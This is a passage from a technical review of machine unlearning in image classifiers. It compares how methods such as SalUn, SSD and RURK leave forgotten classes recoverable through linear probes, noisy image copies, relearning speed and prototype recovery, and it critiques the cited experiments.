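The CIFAR-100 results are hard to explain by hidden memory alone, because the probe recognises the forgotten class more often in the retrained model (85.20%), which never trained on it, than in the original (75.00%) or after SalUn (77.80%). One possible reason is that a network fits its training images very closely, so a probe fitted to those images transfers less well to test images. A network that never trained on the class would represent its training and test images similarly. The comparison also rests on only five classes, with 100 test images each. When Gao and colleagues removed ten classes at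 once, covering two whole superclasses, the order matched CIFAR-10 again, with higher probe accuracy after SalUn (72.66%) than after retraining (60.94%).

### How the class stays hidden

Gao and colleagues trace the difference between outputs and features to the last layer. In a well-trained classifier, the features of each class k gather around their average, and the last layer's weight row for that class, w_k, points towards that average, a pattern called neural collapse. After unlearning, the rows of the retained classes still pointed towards their class averages, but the forgotten class's row did not.

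They also proved what happens in an idealised case. Let μ_k be the average features of the forgotten class, measured from the average over all classes. If the original network has fully collapsed, its features stay fixed, and unlearning minimises the retain loss while raising the forget loss, the last layer ends with

w_k = −(1 − γ) μ_k and w_i ∝ α μ_i + β μ_k for every retained class i,

where α, β and γ lie between 0 and 1. The forgotten class's row reverses direction, as in the airplane example, and the other rows turn slightly towards the forgotten images.

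Real unlearning usually changes the features too, so Gao and colleagues tested the last layer's effect alone by running the same methods with everything else frozen. On CIFAR-10, this version of SalUn had 0.00% accuracy on the forgotten class and 93.38% on the others, compared with 0.00% and 93.19% for full SalUn. The last layer has 5,130 of the network's 11 million weights. A method can therefore pass the output tests for class forgetting without changing any features, much like the "hiding" baseline that Golatkar and colleagues had tested years earlier.

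During random labelling, output accuracy on airplanes fell to nearly zero within the first few training steps, while the probe's accuracy barely changed. Once the predictions are wrong, the loss does little to scatter the class's features.

Gao and colleagues rebuilt the last layer from the class averages at the start of every epoch and kept it fixed in between, so that the network had to move the features to lower its accuracy. With UNSIR on CIFAR-10, this reduced probe accuracy from 85.29% to 31.16%, with 91.79% accuracy on the retained classes. If retraining is the standard, that probe accuracy is 46 points too low. SalUn's probe accuracy fell only to 84.68%, still above the retrained model's, and its output accuracy on the forgotten class rose from zero to 78.07%.

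### Altered copies of forgotten images

Access to the features is not always necessary. Hsu and colleagues studied whether a network that misclassifies a forgotten image may still recognise a slightly altered copy. They define the residual knowledge around an image x with label y as

r(x, y) = P[ m(x′) = y ] / P[ a(x′) = y ],

where m is the unlearned model, a is the retrained model and x′ is a randomly altered copy of x. A ratio above 1 means that the unlearned model recognises the copies more often. They estimated it from 100 noisy copies of each image.

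In the main CIFAR-10 test, the forget set was 2,000 images, half of the airplanes. Fine-tuning and CF-k left the average ratio well above 1, close to the original model's. Gradient ascent and SSD had ratios below 1 even without noise, because they had already made the network misclassify too many airplanes.

An average can hide differences between images, so Hsu and colleagues also counted the images with a ratio above 1 after noisy fine-tuning, which adds random noise to each update. The share peaked at 9.30%, or 186 images, at an image noise level of 0.019 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, which is hard to see.

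This count needs a baseline that the paper does not give. Two networks retrained from different seeds would also each recognise a few noisy images that the other missed. The retrained model's own ratio is 1 only because the formula compares it with itself. The ratio is also undefined if the retrained model misclassifies every copy of an image, which is when recognition by the unlearned model would be most revealing.

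The error rates on the altered copies differ more from the retrained model's, and in the opposite direction. Hsu and colleagues designed RURK to reduce residual knowledge.

| Model | No noise | Noise of 0.0125 | Noise of 0.0314 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0% | 0.6% | 16.6% |
| Retrained | 10.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |
| RURK | 11.1% | 23.3% | 61.9% |
| Noisy fine-tuning | 13.6% | 50.1% | 90.9% |

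At the highest noise level, RURK misclassifies more than twice as many copies as the retrained model. Its predictions differ from the retrained model's on 53.1% of the copies, compared with 25.9% for the original model. Hsu and colleagues consider a ratio below 1 tolerable because the network no longer recognises the person or object. But an outsider who sends noisy copies could take the unusual errors as a sign of unlearning. Testing noisy copies of retained images would show whether the weakness is specific to the forgotten images.

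They also prove that such disagreement is unavoidable in high dimensions, even between models that satisfy a formal guarantee of similarity. The proof uses the fact that a region covering half of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to almost every point on the sphere. The proof also assumes that the two models agree on at most half of all possible inputs, a strong assumption for two classifiers trained on nearly the same photographs.

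### How fast the network relearns

Another test trains the unlearned network on the forgotten images again. If it learns them much faster than a retrained model does, its weights probably still contain something useful about them. Hsu and colleagues counted the epochs until the loss on the forget set came within 5% of the original model's. These are averages over three trials on CIFAR-10:

| Model | Half of the airplanes | All airplanes |
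|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 17.3 | 12.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| CF-k | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| NegGrad+ | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| EU-k | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| SSD | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| Noisy fine-tuning | 20.7 | 8.0 |
| RURK | Over 30 | 1.0 |
| SCRUB | Over 30 | 18.7 |

When the forget set was the whole airplane class, EU-k had the smallest average gap of any method, 0.84 points, but it relearned airplanes almost five times as fast as the retrained model. It had reset only the last layers, so the earlier ones still held features learned partly from airplanes. Gradient ascent made the network misclassify 93.60% of the airplane class, but one epoch of training reversed this.

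In both tests, a network treated with SSD also relearned the forgotten data faster than the retrained model did. There is little other evidence of what SSD leaves inside a network. The network's weights still sped up relearning in the test with half of the airplanes, where SSD over-forgot. The exact ratios are uncertain because the retrained model's time varied widely, with a mean of 17.3 epochs and a standard deviation of 6.7 over the three trials.

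An epoch count ignores how the loss falls on the way to the threshold. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, propose adding up the remaining loss at every step:

delay = Σ_{t=0}^{K} [ L_f(w_t) − L_f(w*) ],

where w_t are the weights after t steps of relearning and w* are the weights once the network has fully relearned the forget set. Suppose that the loss above this final level falls from 2.0 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0 in one network, and from 2.0 to 1.8, 1.0 and 0 in another. Both need three steps, but their delays are 2.6 and 4.8.

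Tran and Woo want this delay to be as large as possible, which rewards damage as well as forgetting. The sum includes the loss before relearning begins, so a network that is very wrong about the forgotten images starts with a larger total. Their upper bound for the delay is also proportional to this initial loss. In tests on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, SalUn had a long delay, but its retain accuracy after forgetting a random 30% of the images was 56.9%, compared with 93.0% for the retrained model. Closeness to the retrained model would be a better target for the delay, as it is for the other scores.

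### Replacing SalUn's mask

If SalUn's mask finds the weights that hold the forgotten data, choosing other weights should leave more of the class in the features. Habbati and colleagues tested this by changing only the mask. For each of ten classes from CIFAR-10 and ten from CIFAR-100, they trained a ResNet-18 and then ran the same relabelling procedure in four ways:

- SalUn's mask trains the half of the weights with the largest forget-set gradients.
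- A random mask trains an equal number of weights chosen by chance.
- A Fisher mask trains the half with the highest diagonal Fisher information on the forget set.
- The unmasked version trains every weight.

The starting network, loss, learning rate, data and number of epochs (ten) were the same each time. The loss was like SalUn's, but it was averaged separately over the forget set and the retain set, so the size of the forget set did not affect their balance. Habbati and colleagues held the frozen weights at their original values and cleared the optimiser's momentum for them, since momentum could have moved them. They ran each class three times, with different random seeds.

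Accuracy on the forgotten class fell to 0% with all four versions. Prototype recovery from five images gave these results:

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.3% | 67.9% |
| SalUn's mask | 93.2% | 25.5% |
| Random mask | 93.9% | 26.7% |
| Fisher mask | 93.4% | 25.6% |
| No mask | 93.6% | 27.4% |
| Retrained | 41.5% | 25.5% |
| Untrained network | 25.5% | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10, all four versions left the class about 52 points easier to recover than retraining did, and the choice of mask changed this by less than one point. The retrained networks trained for only 40 epochs, compared with 182 for the originals, which may have left their features less tightly grouped. That is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because Gao and colleagues trained their reference models for up to 200 epochs and found a similar gap, with nearest-centre accuracy of 93.70% for SalUn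 and 47.06% for retraining.

The difference is much smaller with the linear probe, which recognised 98.0% of the forgotten CIFAR-10 class after SalUn and 91.8% after retraining. A probe trained on thousands of labelled examples can find a boundary around the class even when the retrained network has scattered it, but five examples give a poor estimate of where a scattered class lies. SalUn therefore mainly preserves the compact grouping of the class. A silhouette score measures this directly, with 1 for a tight, well-separated group and about 0 for one that overlaps its neighbours. It averaged 0.66 in the original networks, 0.62 after SalUn and −0.09 after retraining.

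### Testing for equivalence

An ordinary significance test can't establish that two masks work equally well, because it may miss a real difference when the data are noisy. Habbati and colleagues instead used two one-sided tests, deciding in advance that a difference of less than five percentage points would count as equivalent. One test checks whether the data rule out a true difference of −5 points or lower, and the other checks +5 or higher. If the data rule out both, the masks are considered equivalent within that margin.

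On CIFAR-10, every pair of masks passed the equivalence test on both prototype recovery and the linear probe, with p-values below 0.001. The margin is wide for the probe, since retraining differs from SalUn by only 6.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.1 on CIFAR-100. But the measured differences between masks were at most 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on CIFAR-100, so the result would probably have been the same with a much narrower margin.

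On CIFAR-100, prototype recovery showed neither a clear difference nor equivalence among SalUn's mask, the random mask and no mask, because results for the same class sometimes varied by 20 to 44 points between seeds. Habbati and colleagues estimate that the test would need about 40 classes, four times as many as they used. The retrained model also scored barely above an untrained network, so the test had little left to detect. Probe results varied less, and by that measure the masks were equivalent on CIFAR-100 too.

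### Why different masks do the same thing

Habbati and colleagues attribute the result to large gradients in the network's late layers. ResNet-18 has an initial layer, four groups of layers and a final classifier. The last two groups and the classifier account for about 92% of the sum of squared gradients on the forget set for CIFAR-10, and 81% for CIFAR-100. They argue that every mask ends up changing the same part of the network because the late layers dominate before any mask is applied. Features from the first three groups barely changed during unlearning, while those from the fourth changed a great deal, which is consistent with this explanation.

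The 92% is close to what a random mask would give, because the paper's breakdown of the mask by region implies that the last two groups and the classifier contain about 94% of all the weights. The gradient of the relabelling loss, which drives the updates, is more concentrated in these layers, at 99% on CIFAR-10. Still, the size of the last group may be explanation enough, since any mask that selects half of the network leaves about four million trainable weights in that group alone, which is plenty to change the predictions.

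They also compared the masks for different classes using the Jaccard index, which is the number of weights that both masks select divided by the number that at least one selects. Two random masks that each select half the weights have an expected index of 1/3. The right-hand column converts the index J into the share of one mask's weights that the other also selects, 2J/(1 + J).

| Compared with the forgotten class's mask, CIFAR-10 | Jaccard index | Selected weights in common |
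|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.333 | 50% |
| Mask for another class | 0.397 | 57% |
| Mask for the retain set | 0.395 | 57% |
| Mask for the same images with random labels | 0.674 | 81% |
| Fisher mask for the same images | 0.832 | 91% |

In the table, SalUn's masks for two classes have only slightly more in common than two random masks, and they differ in over 40% of their weights. This doesn't support Habbati and colleagues' conclusion that SalUn selects largely the same weights regardless of the class being forgotten. The masks depend strongly on the images used to compute them, but the difference could come from the class or just from the particular photographs. Comparing masks computed from two halves of the same class would help to show which.

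Another check found that SalUn's mask overlaps a random mask exactly as much as chance predicts. Any fixed mask would overlap a random one by that much, so this isn't evidence that SalUn selects weights at random. Its mask in fact selected 99% of the classifier's weights on CIFAR-10. The ablation found that masks selecting quite different weights leave the same class structure, which is better evidence than the overlap figures.

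On CIFAR-10, the Fisher mask shares 91% of its weights with SalUn's mask, so the two were almost certain to give similar results. The random mask is therefore a more informative comparison.

### Freezing the late layers

If the late layers explain why the masks agree, a mask that excludes them should behave differently. Habbati and colleagues froze the fourth group and the classifier, which left 24.8% of the weights trainable, and repeated the experiment.

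| Model | Probe, CIFAR-10 | Probe, CIFAR-100 | Prototypes, CIFAR-10 | Prototypes, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 98.0% | 92.5% | 93.2% | 25.5% |
| Late layers frozen | 96.8% | 92.2% | 92.1% | 59.0% |
| Retrained | 91.8% | 87.4% | 41.5% | 25.4% |

The network still forgot the class in its outputs, with accuracy between 0% and 4% in all 60 runs. Output forgetting therefore does not require changes to the late weights, which contradicts part of the gradient-based explanation. The early layers changed what reached the late ones, so the frozen classifier gave the images another label. Unlearning can hide a class by turning its classifier row, as Gao and colleagues described, but it can also move the whole group of images across a fixed boundary.

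Prototype recovery on CIFAR-100 depends on which layers change. With the late layers frozen, recovery stayed close to the original model's 67.9%. When the late layers could change, recovery fell to the retrained model's level, but the probe still recognised the class about five points more often than after retraining. An auditor who relied on prototypes alone would have judged SalUn equal to retraining on CIFAR-100. Masks are therefore equivalent when they are spread over the whole network, but not for every choice of weights.

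### How this fits with SalUn's own results

Fan and colleagues found that the mask greatly improved random labelling, but they measured the network's outputs after it forgot a random tenth of CIFAR-10. In that setting, the mask seems to help by preventing over-forgetting. In class forgetting, the network should stop predicting the forgotten class altogether, and all of Habbati and colleagues' versions did so.

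Both results can therefore be right, because a mask may restrain the outputs on a random sample without changing how a removed class groups in the features. Habbati and colleagues say they do not dispute SalUn's output results. Neither study tested a random mask on random-sample forgetting in classifiers.

The ablation covers only ResNet-18 and class forgetting, and it may not have used random labels. In all three versions for which Habbati and colleagues report the errors, the network assigned most images of each CIFAR-10 class to the next class in the dataset's numbering. For example, airplanes became automobiles, and trucks, the last class, became airplanes, the first. They attribute the errors to the geometry of the features, but a fixed replacement label is a more likely cause, because some consecutive classes, such as horses and ships, do not look alike. A fixed label would affect all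 the masks equally, so the comparison between them stands, but moving a class to a single new label may keep it more compact than scattering its images over many labels.

The Fisher mask does not test SSD either, because it only selects which weights to train, whereas SSD dampens weights. Gao and colleagues did not include SSD, so neither study shows whether its dampening breaks up a class's features.

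### If the attacker sees only outputs

Someone who can only send images to a network and read its predictions cannot fit a probe to its features. If those predictions matched a retrained model's on every possible image, this person could learn nothing from what remained inside the network. The benchmarks check much less. They usually measure accuracy and run one attack on a fixed set of unaltered images.

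Features that survive can also affect the outputs. After unlearning with SalUn, Habbati and colleagues' network classified 96% of automobiles as birds, whereas a retrained network would mostly classify them as trucks. An attacker who sees only the predicted labels would need just a few dozen photographs of cars to detect the difference. Such an attacker could also look for differences using noisy copies of forgotten images.

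The surviving features matter directly when other people receive the weights. If a company publishes its network or gives it to a customer, the recipient could fit a probe or retrain it on the forgotten class. The company could also restore part of what it removed by later fine-tuning the network on similar images. Shrishak believes that erasure must remove the data's influence from the model, and anyone who agrees would object to what remains even if nobody could recover it.

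The distinction matters in face recognition because many systems identify people by comparing the features of a new photograph with those of stored reference photographs, which is close to prototype recovery. If a person's images still form a compact group after unlearning, new reference photographs would make that person recognisable again. But these systems are built to recognise people who were never in the training data, so a network retrained without those images might recognise the person too. In that case, deleting the stored reference photographs would do more to stop recognition than changing the network.
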